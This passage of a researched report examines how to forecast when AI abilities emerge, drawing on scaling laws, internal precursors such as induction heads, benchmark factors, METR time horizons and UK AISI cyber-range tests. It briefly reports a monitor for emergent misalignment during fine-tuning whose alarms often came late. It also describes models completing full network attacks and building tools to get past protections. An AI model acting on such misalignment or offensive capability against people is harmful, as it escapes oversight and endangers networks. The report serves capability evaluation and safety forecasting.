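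The evidence also doesn't show how often these methods would predict a take-off that never comes. Snell and colleagues, like Wu and Lo, checked their forecasts only on tasks that larger models had already learned, which was necessary for comparing predicted and actual take-offs. Researchers could test for false alarms using tasks on which much larger models still perform no better than chance.

Even where the emergence law works, it forecasts only about a fourfold increase in compute ahead. Snell and colleagues contrast this with the thousandfold range over which OpenAI forecast GPT-4's coding score, although OpenAI's small models could already solve some of those problems. Training compute can grow much more than fourfold between model generations. Meta trained the largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens. The largest model of the next generation, Llama 3.1,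 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which took more than 40 times the compute. A fourfold lead covers a little over a third of that increase on a logarithmic scale. Outsiders mostly cannot do this calculation for the leading closed models of 2026. If their developers have relied more on post-training, the latest increases in pretraining compute may be smaller, perhaps within a fourfold lead, but the forecast would leave out the effects of post-training.

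## Signals inside a network that come before an ability

Researchers can measure a network's internal state as well as its inputs (parameters, training text and compute) and its outputs (losses and scores). Halfway through a training run, the random seed and the text processed so far can affect the finished model only through the network's current state. A forecaster who could read that state perfectly would not need to know the seed or the order of that text.

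Nobody can read billions of weights directly, so researchers look for a precursor, a measurable change inside the network that comes before the ability shows in its answers. Adding a precursor to the input variables captures part of what was previously in u, the unmeasured variables, including the effect of the random seed. It doesn't capture what happens later in the run, such as the remaining training text and any change in the learning rate.

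### Grokking and progress measures

Some small networks first memorise their training examples and only much later, suddenly, start getting new examples right, which researchers call grokking. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied it in a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 113, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a 113-hour clock. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The network soon got every training pair right, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until about epoch 10,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training pairs), when it rose to nearly 100%.

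From the finished network's weights, they worked out how it adds. It turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is nine twelfths of a turn and 5 is five twelfths. Together they make one full turn and two twelfths, which is 2. The network does this at five frequencies at once, and its score for a possible answer c to the sum a + b is roughly a weighted sum of five waves:

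score(c) ≈ Σ αₖ · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

The five values of k are the key frequencies, and αₖ is the weight of each wave. At the right answer every cosine equals 1, and at the wrong answers the waves partly cancel. When Nanda and colleagues removed the key frequencies from the output, performance fell to chance. Removing all the other frequencies improved performance slightly.

"Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability" found that a small network trained on modular addition computes its answers using a few key frequencies. The paper used this finding to define two progress measures, numbers that change steadily while the ability still seems absent. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the key frequencies remain in its output. Excluded loss is its loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed, so it rises as the network comes to rely on addition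 instead of memorized answers.

| Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Loss on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 (memorisation) | High | Falls | High |
| 1,400 to 9,400 (circuit formation) | Begins to fall | Rises | Stays high |
| 9,400 to 14,000 (cleanup) | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

For 8,000 epochs, the network was developing a method of addition, but its answers to new pairs of numbers did not improve. They improved suddenly only when weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking the weights, removed the memorised answers.

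These measures explain the jump but could not have forecast it. Calculating restricted loss at epoch 5,000 requires the key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues found by examining the finished network. They acknowledge that they have no general way to predict when the sudden change will happen.

### Induction heads and the previous-token head

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied a sudden change in language models. Each attention head in a transformer has an attention pattern, the weights that determine how much each token draws on each earlier one. An induction head continues repeated sequences. If "Dursleys" has already appeared in a text, the head makes "leys" more probable the next time the model reads "Durs". It can also mislead the model. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, where "Dursley" follows the first two uses of "Mrs", models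 became worse at predicting "Potter" in "Mrs Potter".

The mechanism needs two heads in different layers. A previous-token head in the earlier layer adds information about the preceding token to each position. The induction head then gives most weight to positions whose preceding token matches the current one, and raises the probability of the token there. A standard one-layer transformer cannot do this, because the second head needs the output of the first.

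Olsson and colleagues examined 34 transformers at successive points in training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly, between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. During the same period, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Before this period, the gap between their loss on the 50th token of a passage and their lower loss on the 500th was less than 0.15. Afterwards it was about 0.4.

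The induction head is a poor warning sign, since it forms at the same time as the ability. The previous-token head is more promising because the induction head depends on it. Olsson and colleagues also tested a modified design in which any head could use the preceding token directly, which made a separate previous-token head unnecessary. With this change, one-layer models acquired the ability and deeper models acquired it sooner, as one would expect if the need to form a previous-token head had delayed it.

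The evidence that induction heads cause the improvement is strong only for small models. In the smallest ones, which have only attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the improvement. Olsson and colleagues did not run this test on their largest models, for which they had only about 15 snapshots per run.

The window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens doesn't apply to every training set-up. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that the time an induction head takes to form in a minimal version of the task grows with the square of the input's length.

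### Copying attention patterns into an earlier checkpoint

Baherwani and colleagues tested directly whether attention patterns hold an ability back. They used the 50 Pythia training runs described earlier, ten at each of five sizes. For every run that learned a task, they found the first checkpoint that gave the right answer to a test prompt and the checkpoint just before it. They ran the earlier checkpoint on the same prompt, but replaced one head's attention pattern with the pattern from the later checkpoint, and repeated this for every head. They then replaced the patterns of the 16 heads that had raised the probability of the right answer most, all at the same time.

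The earlier checkpoint then performed almost as well as the later one, although none of its weights had changed. It could already do most of the processing it needed but was using information from the wrong tokens. The result held for continuing a repeated sequence of numbers, completing a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people in a sentence receives something from the other. On average, each ability appeared earlier in larger models.

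A network's loss can stay flat simply because the network has not yet found the right attention pattern. In one artificial task, each cell in a row depends on three neighbouring cells in the row before. A network trained on rows of 512 cells made no progress in 10,000 steps, but it began to improve after about 100 steps when Baherwani and colleagues biased its attention towards the right three cells.

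Copying the patterns establishes a cause but gives little advance warning. Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart for most of the run, and the patterns and the ability appeared between the same two checkpoints. The patterns may have come first, but the checkpoints are too far apart to tell.

The relevant heads also varied with the wording of the test. On the number-copying task, the overlap between different prompts' sets of 16 heads averaged 0.23 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (identical), compared with 0.05 for heads picked at random. Baherwani and colleagues note that all these abilities are basic and that every model had fewer than a billion parameters.

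### Forecasting when each run will learn to copy

Forecasting from a precursor requires fixing a rule in advance and measuring how much warning it gives. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, does this for induction, using the previous-token head as the precursor. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its main experiments use two-layer transformers trained on artificial languages.

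Howe trained 30 of these networks with identical settings but different random seeds. Sequences in the artificial language often repeated, so a network could lower its loss by learning to copy. The ability counted as present once the network's advantage on repeated sequences reached 2 units of loss in two consecutive tests. This happened between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm went off when the attention pattern of a first-layer head came close enough to that of a previous-token head.

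Runs with an early alarm also learned to copy early. The rank correlation between the two times was 0.977, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. The alarm came a median of 975 steps before the model learned to copy, or about 15% of training.

Howe also tried an alarm based on training loss, with the best threshold chosen in hindsight. It had the same correlation, 0.977, but a median lead of only 50 steps, and in the worst case it came 25 steps after the ability appeared. The correlation alone would have been misleading, because the loss alarm was detecting the change as it happened.

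Howe used 15 of the runs to set a forecast interval of 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. In the other 15 runs, every network learned to copy within that interval. Without an alarm, a forecaster would have needed an interval 1,750 steps wide to cover all 30 runs. Howe then kept the rule unchanged and tested it on new networks, trained with settings that had not been used to set it. The networks learned to copy within the interval in all 10 runs with a wider network and less repetition, and in 9 of 10 runs with a different language.

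The rule held in these tests partly because neither change had much effect on the speed of learning. Halving the learning rate made the gap between alarm and ability 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size (the amount of text per training step) made it 2.35 times as long. The ratio of alarm time to ability time was much steadier, and Howe does not know why. Across 80 runs, the alarm came after a median of 84% of the steps needed to reach the ability, with a range of 74% to 90%.

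A new rule based on this ratio predicts that the ability will appear at between 1.11 and 1.36 times the step of the alarm. It was right in all five runs at a new learning rate, but it is much less precise. For example, an alarm at step 5,500 gives an interval of 1,375 steps, from step 6,105 to step 7,480. This is not much narrower than the 1,750-step interval that covered the first 30 runs without any alarm. The new rule is therefore mainly useful when the settings have changed and a developer has no earlier runs to go by.

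Howe found the same order of events in public models of up to a billion parameters. After 1 billion training tokens, OLMo-2 had a previous-token head but could not yet copy. It could copy at the next checkpoint tested, after 21 billion tokens. The checkpoints are too far apart to show whether an alarm could predict when each run would acquire the ability. In all five sets of Pythia checkpoints that Howe examined, the ability appeared between about 1.1 and 2.1 billion tokens, with no checkpoint in between. Differences between seeds as small as those among the 30 artificial-language runs could easily be missed in that gap.

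### False alarms

An early alarm is useless if it goes off in every run. The false-alarm rate is the share of runs without the ability in which the alarm goes off. Measuring it requires networks that never acquire the ability, so Howe trained 15 of them. Ten learned from text without any repetition, so copying would not have helped them, and the other five had only one layer. The alarm did not go off in any of the 15.

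Howe then designed a language that should trigger false alarms. In the first language, the current token was enough to predict the next one unless a sequence was repeating. In the new language, the token before the current one also mattered, so a previous-token head was useful even to a network that would never learn to copy. Howe trained ten networks that could not learn to copy, and the alarm went off in all ten.

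When Howe required a second signal in the same test, a small early gain on repeated sequences, none of the ten blocked runs produced an alarm. In ten other runs that did learn to copy, the order of the alarms matched the order of the abilities exactly, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. The second signal wasn't reliable alone either, since it briefly misfired in two of ten runs.

Howe describes the false-alarm rate as certified because the properly combined alarm did not go off in any of the 33 blocked runs. But with only 33 runs, the true rate could be as high as about 9%, at 95% confidence. Suppose a developer watches for 100 abilities, five of which will appear, and the alarm goes off for all five. At a false-alarm rate of 9%, it would also go off for about nine of the other 95, so only five of the 14 alarms would be right.

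Howe's results on grokking, from 466 runs, were less encouraging. On modular arithmetic, no rule kept the false-alarm rate to 5%. Some blocked runs formed the right internal structure but never got new examples right, and they showed stronger signs of progress than successful runs did before succeeding. A progress measure like those of Nanda and colleagues may therefore improve steadily without the ability ever appearing. Another signal seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning but failed on new runs. It had mostly been detecting Howe's changes to the training rather than the approach of the ability.

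A monitor can also have few false alarms and still give little advance warning. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tested a monitor for emergent misalignment, broad misbehaviour that a model picks up from fine-tuning on a narrow task. False positives made up 2% of its results, and all of them came from runs that later crossed the danger threshold. In the 24 runs where the researchers could compare the times, the alarm came before the model crossed the threshold in four, at the same step in 16, and afterward in four.

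### Abilities with a known mechanism

To use such an alarm, a developer must name the ability before training starts and know which parts of the network produce it and which of those forms first. Researchers learned about the previous-token head by analyzing networks that could already copy. If no network has an ability yet, nobody can find its precursor this way. Howe acknowledges that most abilities of concern have no known precursor, and that developers of the largest models have a single run and no blocked runs for comparison.

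*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, lists precursors for two other abilities. Circuits for recalling facts form before factual knowledge appears in a model's outputs, and attention patterns that follow sentence structure form before a jump in grammatical skill. But nearly all such evidence is retrospective, because researchers identify a signal in the finished network and then look for it in saved checkpoints. Barez and colleagues conclude that these signals need testing on future results before anyone relies on them.

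A developer could examine the internals of its current model to find what produces a worrying ability, then watch for that precursor during the next training run. This might show how early the next model will acquire the ability, but it wouldn't cover abilities that first appear in that model.

### One training run and a series of model sizes

Howe forecasts the training step at which a particular network will acquire an ability. Before anyone trains a larger network, Snell and colleagues use their emergence law to forecast whether it will have the ability. Success at the first task does not imply success at the second. Howe's one-layer networks showed no precursor, yet every two-layer network trained on the same language learned to copy. When a larger network can form a mechanism that a smaller one cannot, the absence of a precursor in the smaller network is no evidence about the larger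 one.

An alarm during a training run also comes after the developer has paid for much of the training. Suppose the 84% ratio held for a large model, which nobody has shown, and that training took 100 days. An ability that appeared on day 90 would set off the alarm around day 76, leaving two weeks for closer testing or a pause. An ability that appeared on day 2 would give about eight hours' notice. Olsson and colleagues estimate that large models form induction heads in the first 1 to 2% of training, so the warning for that ability would be a few hours.

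Precursors might still help forecast across model sizes. Baherwani and colleagues found that larger models acquire the relevant attention patterns earlier and in more of their seeds. A forecaster could train several seeds at each of a few small sizes, record how often and how early the pattern forms, and extend both trends to the planned model. Neither Baherwani and colleagues nor Howe tested such a forecast. The method would also require the pattern to form at least occasionally in some of the small models, so it would fail for a mechanism that needs more layers than any of them have.

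## Forecasting from benchmark factors and release dates

Most of the methods described so far need material that only a model's developer has, such as its training text, checkpoints or weights. For the leading models, outsiders often don't know how much compute went into training. They can usually see a model's scores on public benchmarks and its release date, and either can serve as an input variable. Both carry information about causes of capability that the developer keeps secret, though neither is itself a cause. A high MMLU score, for example, reflects the combined effect of the training text, the tuning and the length of training. A forecast based on it therefore accounts for part of u, the omitted variables, without anyone having to measure them separately.

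### Three factors from eight benchmarks

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) starts from a table of 77 pretrained models' scores on eight benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K, HellaSwag and HumanEval. The models belong to 21 families. A family is a set of models that one developer trained in much the same way at different sizes, such as the Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

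Models that do well on one of these tests tend to do well on the others, so eight scores contain less information than they seem to. Principal component analysis condenses them. It finds the weighted sum of the eight scores that varies most between models, then the weighted sum that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. Each sum is a latent capability factor, a number inferred from many benchmark scores that summarises how capable a model is. Ruan and colleagues keep three, which together account for about 97% of the variation in the table:

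- General capability gives positive weight to all eight tests and accounts for nearly 80% of the variation alone.
- Reasoning gives positive weight to mathematics and coding and negative weight to everyday common sense.
- Programming depends mostly on HumanEval.

Within a family, each factor S rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute C:

S = θ · log C + ν

The constants θ and ν differ between families. Ten times the compute raises general capability by 0.52 in the Llama 2 family but by only 0.13 in OPT, an older family from Meta. Gaining ten percentage points on each of the eight tests raises it by 0.26, which, by the fitted lines, would take about three times the compute for Llama 2 and a hundred times for OPT. The lines fit closely, but Llama 2 has only three sizes, and three points often lie near a straight line.

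The last step maps the factors to a new task through an S-shaped curve:

score = σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The forecaster estimates α and the three β values from models that have already taken the new test. If the sum in brackets rises from −4 to −2 to 0, the score rises from 2% to 12% to 50%, so steady progress in the factors can look like a sudden rise on the task. The curve is the same for every family, so Ruan and colleagues can use dozens of models, where an earlier study might have had five across a huge range of scale. Having more models makes it easier to distinguish a steep curve from a jump.

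### Predicting stronger models from weaker ones

To test the method, Ruan and colleagues fitted it to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B (8.4 × 10²² FLOPs) and predicted the scores of the other 30. They chose four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent. Many of the 47 models were already almost perfect on the two arithmetic tasks, so they lowered the compute limit to a quarter for those tasks. They also removed GSM8K from the table for the same two tasks. The figures below are typical errors on the stronger models, in percentage points, calculated from the mean squared errors in the paper.

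| Task | Forecast from training compute | Forecast from the three factors |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 | 6 |
| Questions in Persian | 14 | 6 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 | 11 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 | 10 |

The fitted curve for unscrambling words gives a score of 9% for a model as capable as Llama 2 7B and 47% for one as capable as a Llama 2 model trained with 12 times as much compute. Ruan and colleagues conclude that such abilities follow a smooth curve, and that forecasters can often find the steep part using models that score only slightly above chance.

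However, the comparison in the table is uneven. To predict how well a strong model unscrambles words, the method uses that model's own scores on MMLU and the other benchmarks, while the forecast from compute does not. The experiment therefore tests whether a model's scores on familiar tests predict its score on an unfamiliar one. This is useful to someone who has just gained access to a new model, but a developer deciding whether to train a model does not have these scores yet.

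The method also did well on agent tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions to reach a goal. Ruan and colleagues held back the top tenth of the models on each of two agent benchmarks, including GPT-4 on both, and fitted the curve to the rest. The typical error was about 1.5 points on AgentBench and 6 on AgentBoard, but these estimates are imprecise because so few models were held back.

Chain-of-thought prompting is a harder case, because experiments on small models can make it look useless. Ruan and colleagues fitted one curve to GSM8K scores without chain-of-thought prompting and another to scores with it. The gap between the curves was 10 points at the level of Llama 2 7B and 46 points with 12 times the compute, and the stronger models' scores were close to both curves. A forecaster can thus predict how much a technique will help larger models, provided that someone has discovered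 it and tried it on enough smaller ones.

In May 2024 the researchers published their curves and promised to check them against later models. By September they had tested 20 such models, including Llama 3.1 405B, and they report that the predictions for the four emergent tasks held up. This is stronger evidence than the original test, which split existing models into weak and strong, because nobody could have adjusted the method to fit models that didn't exist yet.

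### Six routes to a benchmark score

Forecasting the capabilities of a model that nobody has trained requires first predicting its factors. Ruan and colleagues' fitted lines can predict these factors from compute, but only within a known family. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) object that later families use compute more efficiently, so a line fitted to an old family will underestimate future models. They instead forecast frontier performance, the best score any model has reached by a given date or with a given amount of compute.

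They compare six ways to forecast a benchmark score, starting from either training compute or release date. From either one, a forecaster can predict the score directly with an S-shaped curve, or first predict a general measure of capability with a straight line and then convert it to a score with an S-shaped curve. The two measures they try are the general-capability factor of Ruan and colleagues and the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. A lead of 100 Elo points corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons.

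Pimpale and colleagues back-tested each route on 38 models, which they sorted by release date into four groups. They fitted the route to the oldest group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the oldest two and predicted the third, then fitted it to the oldest three and predicted the newest. The table shows the typical error on frontier models over six benchmarks, in percentage points.

| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
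|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| General-capability factor | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date is a poor predictor of an individual model's score, because developers release weak and strong models in the same month. When Pimpale and colleagues predicted every model's score, not just the frontier, date was the worst of the four inputs they tried, with an error of 14.6 points compared with 6.8 for the general-capability factor. But the record score at a given date reflects everything that developers have learned and spent up to then, including better algorithms, which compute alone does not measure. A forecast from the date assumes that their combined effect will keep growing at its usual rate.

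The ranking of the routes is uncertain. Few models are on the frontier, and some test periods lasted only two months, so the back-test provides little evidence about forecasts a year ahead.

### Three forecasts for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues then forecast performance on three benchmarks for agents. They predicted Elo from release date, then performance on the benchmarks from Elo. They used Elo because almost every leading model had a rating, while many lacked the other scores. SWE-bench Verified tests agents on fixing real software bugs, Cybench tests them on computer-security exercises, and RE-Bench compares them with human experts at machine-learning engineering.

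They made separate forecasts for a simple scaffold and for the best public ones. A scaffold is the program that gives a model its tools and feeds the results back to it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public scaffold known to use that model. The release date and Elo rating were the same in both cases, so the whole difference comes from u.

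| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026, simple scaffold | Forecast, best public scaffolds | Date of strong performance, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1, the expert level, in December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

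The dates for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench assume the best scaffolds, and the date for RE-Bench assumes the ordinary set-up of the available results.

The forecast of 87% on SWE-bench Verified was somewhat too high. One of the highest published scores at the end of 2025 was the 80.9% that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecast might be too low, because their data mostly predated reasoning models. Still, an error of about six points over most of a year is smaller than expected from the back-test. The forecast for the simple scaffold is harder to check, because newer models would have to be run in the same scaffold.

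The forecast intervals are wide even for a single benchmark score. The interval for RE-Bench spans almost eight years, starting six months after the paper appeared. A government could not plan safeguards around such a wide interval, but it would learn that expert-level performance might be very close.

### One number for every model

Forecasters who follow progress over several years have a further problem, since benchmarks wear out. Once the best models get nearly everything right, a test cannot distinguish them, and a factor built from such tests stops rising too. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines results from many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its model resembles those that psychologists use to compare students who took different exams:

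score = σ(a · (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. Epoch estimates all of them together from the table of results. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If a were 0.1, a model ten points above the difficulty would score 73%, and one twenty points above it 88%. Epoch can compare two models tested on different benchmarks through other models tested on both, so it can add harder benchmarks as old ones become too easy.

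The index ranks models, but the size of a gap between them is harder to interpret. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units, as a thermometer does. If ten points at the top of an index represent a different amount of improvement from ten points lower down, a straight line on the graph cannot show that progress is steady. The line may still predict next year's index value well, but converting that value into particular abilities requires another fitted curve.

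METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, uses a unit that is easier to understand. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, its 2025 paper, introduced the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR pays professionals to do software, machine-learning and security tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve:

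chance of success = σ(b · (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human needs to complete the task, b measures how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon. Human time replaces the difficulty D in Epoch's formula, so METR measures difficulty directly instead of inferring it from models' scores.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects several misunderstandings of the term "time horizon". A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and models usually finish much faster. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, who take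 longer than an experienced employee would. The tasks also have clear goals that a program can check, unlike most jobs.

### How the data window changes a forecast

The 2025 paper found that the time horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. A forecaster must therefore decide which years to fit. When METR revised its measurements in January 2026, it put Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. It calculated a doubling time of 196.5 days from the full series since 2019 and 88.6 days from the models since 2024. After n days, the forecast is

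horizon = 320 minutes × 2^(n / doubling time)

The full series gives a one-year forecast of 320 × 2^(365/196.5), or about 1,160 minutes (19 hours). The recent data give 320 × 2^(365/88.6), or about 5,560 minutes (93 hours). The second forecast is nearly five times the first because it uses a shorter doubling time.

A trend fitted to a longer window of release dates includes more models, so a few unusual ones affect it less, but it averages over a period when developers trained models differently. A shorter window reflects a real change sooner, but a lucky run of releases can distort it more easily. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated a doubling time of about 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. How well a trend fits past data does not settle which figure to use, because that depends on whether the recent causes of growth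 will continue.

METR could not have tested either one-year forecast with the tasks it had in early 2026, because it considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable and the forecasts were 19 and 93 hours. In November it published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title includes the claim that measurement is becoming more difficult. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report by The Information, GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons have been doubling about every 3.6 months.

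OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, a little over nine months after Claude Opus 4.5 came out. For that date, the forecast from the full series is about 14 hours, and the forecast from recent data is about 49. If "about a working week" means 40 hours, the forecast from recent data was much closer. The check is rough because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime and the phrase could cover a wide range.

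A measurement of AI progress at Anthropic also depends on the years compared. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined an index of benchmark results that Anthropic uses. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR cautioned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later period look faster. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research, though with great uncertainty. Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

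Even an accurate extrapolation of a time horizon may not forecast useful work well. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares such extrapolations with data from OpenAI and Google on how their employees use AI. He argues that the extrapolations greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that models can complete, and that the gap is growing. He finds that the horizon for OpenAI's internal work, at an 80% success rate, grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than in an extension of METR's chart. METR has also found that models do worse on messier tasks, and worse still when people judge the work as a whole. Both trends can be right because they describe different tasks, so a forecaster interested in research work should not use a doubling time measured on tasks that a program can check.

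### The UK's cyber trend as a live test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published a series of estimates that show a trend forecast failing. AISI measures the time horizon for finding and exploiting security weaknesses at an 80% success rate. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at 16 minutes. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable, so the estimates understate what the models can do.

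In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months. These rates correspond to growth by factors of 2.8 and 5.9 a year. AISI then tested two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and both performed well above either trend. In May, AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

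AISI had checked how much its February estimate depended on any one model. Leaving out a single model kept the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, but this apparent precision did not help with the next two releases. Such a check uses only the models already in the data, so it cannot show whether the next model will come from the same process.

It is also unclear how far the two models exceeded the trend, because they completed nearly all of the longest tasks in AISI's test. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five every time, and the sixth as well when AISI removed the token limit. When a model never fails, the test can give only a lower bound on its time horizon.

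AISI also uses cyber ranges, simulated company networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", which requires a 32-step attack. A later checkpoint of the same model completed it in 6 of 10 attempts. That checkpoint also completed "Cooling Tower", a range no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Someone who recorded only model names and release dates would have missed this improvement, because the model's name had not changed.

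The next range was much harder. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, the target is a well-protected network with no attack route planted by AISI. Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had spent five months preparing the range, and a model solved it the first time it was used, The Jakarta Post reported in *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the test had been expected to hold until the following year, according to Metro Libre's *Dos modelos de OpenAI superan exigente prueba de seguridad informática*. The people who formed that expectation had years of their own measurements and still underestimated the pace of progress.

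The change from no successes to complete success is partly due to all-or-nothing scoring, since GPT-5.6 Sol may have come close without reaching the goal. The conditions also favoured the attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats: the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI did not use its first two ranges to estimate time horizons because two were too few. Zero Energy therefore shows that progress continued after May but doesn't yield a new doubling time.

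### Abilities that no test in the table measures

Principal component analysis builds its factors from variation in models' scores. If every model scores zero on a benchmark, that benchmark gets no weight in any factor. The method therefore cannot detect an ability that no model yet has, even when the table already includes the right test. If the test is missing, the method cannot detect the ability whether or not models have it. Ruan and colleagues' three factors explain 97% of the variation in eight particular tests, but this figure does not measure what share of all abilities those tests cover.

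Their own results show how much a forecast can depend on one benchmark. Of the original benchmarks, HumanEval had the largest weight in predicting performance on both agent benchmarks, and it is the only one that directly measures programming. If it had been left out, nothing in the other seven scores would have shown that a test was missing. Two models with the same general knowledge but very different programming skills would have looked nearly alike, and the forecast of their performance as agents would probably have been worse.

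New tests can also reveal weaknesses that a rising index doesn't show. METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models assessed philosophical arguments less well than people did. In the same update, time horizons on checkable tasks were still growing exponentially.

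On Zero Energy, the OpenAI models showed an unexpected strength. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments to test them and built their own tools to get past the network's protections. According to Help Net Security, AISI said that none of its earlier ranges had produced this behaviour. The models may have had the ability before AISI built a network that required it. Extrapolating from the earlier results could have suggested that the next models would complete longer attacks, but those results included no score for original security research.

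## Variables that were left out of the forecast

A curve fitted to release dates or compute also includes the past effects of the omitted variables, u. It can therefore fit every past model perfectly and still fail on the next one if u no longer changes with the input variables, x, as it did before.

### An invented example

Suppose that a model's success rate p on some task depends on its pretraining compute and its post-training. The effects are easiest to add in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where 0 corresponds to a success rate of 50%. Each tenfold increase in compute raises the log-odds by 0.5, and so does each unit of post-training. So far, developers have added one unit of post-training with every tenfold increase in compute.

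| Compute, relative to the first model | Units of post-training | Log-odds | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −3 | 5% |
| 10 | 1 | −2 | 12% |
| 100 | 2 | −1 | 27% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0 | 50% |

A forecaster who records only compute sees the log-odds of success rise by 1.0 for each tenfold increase. For the next model, which has ten times the compute of the last, the forecaster predicts a log-odds of 1, or a 73% success rate. The forecast is correct if developers add the usual one unit of post-training. If they add none, the log-odds rise by only 0.5 and the model succeeds 62% of the time. If they add three units, the log-odds rise by 0.5 + 1.5 = 2 and it succeeds 88% of the time.

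More generally, let β be the true effect of x, γ the effect of u, and δ the amount by which u has risen per unit of x. Then

fitted slope = β + γδ

actual log-odds − forecast log-odds = γ · (Δu − δ · Δx)

where Δx and Δu are the changes in the next model. The error depends on how far u departs from its old relation to x, and the four past models contain no information about that. They lie exactly on a straight line, so an error range calculated from them has zero width.

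Adding post-training as an input variable would not by itself fix the forecast. Because compute and post-training always rose together, an effect of 1.0 for compute and none for post-training fits the table just as well as an effect of 0.5 for each. The forecaster needs at least one model in which they changed separately.

### What developers can change after pretraining

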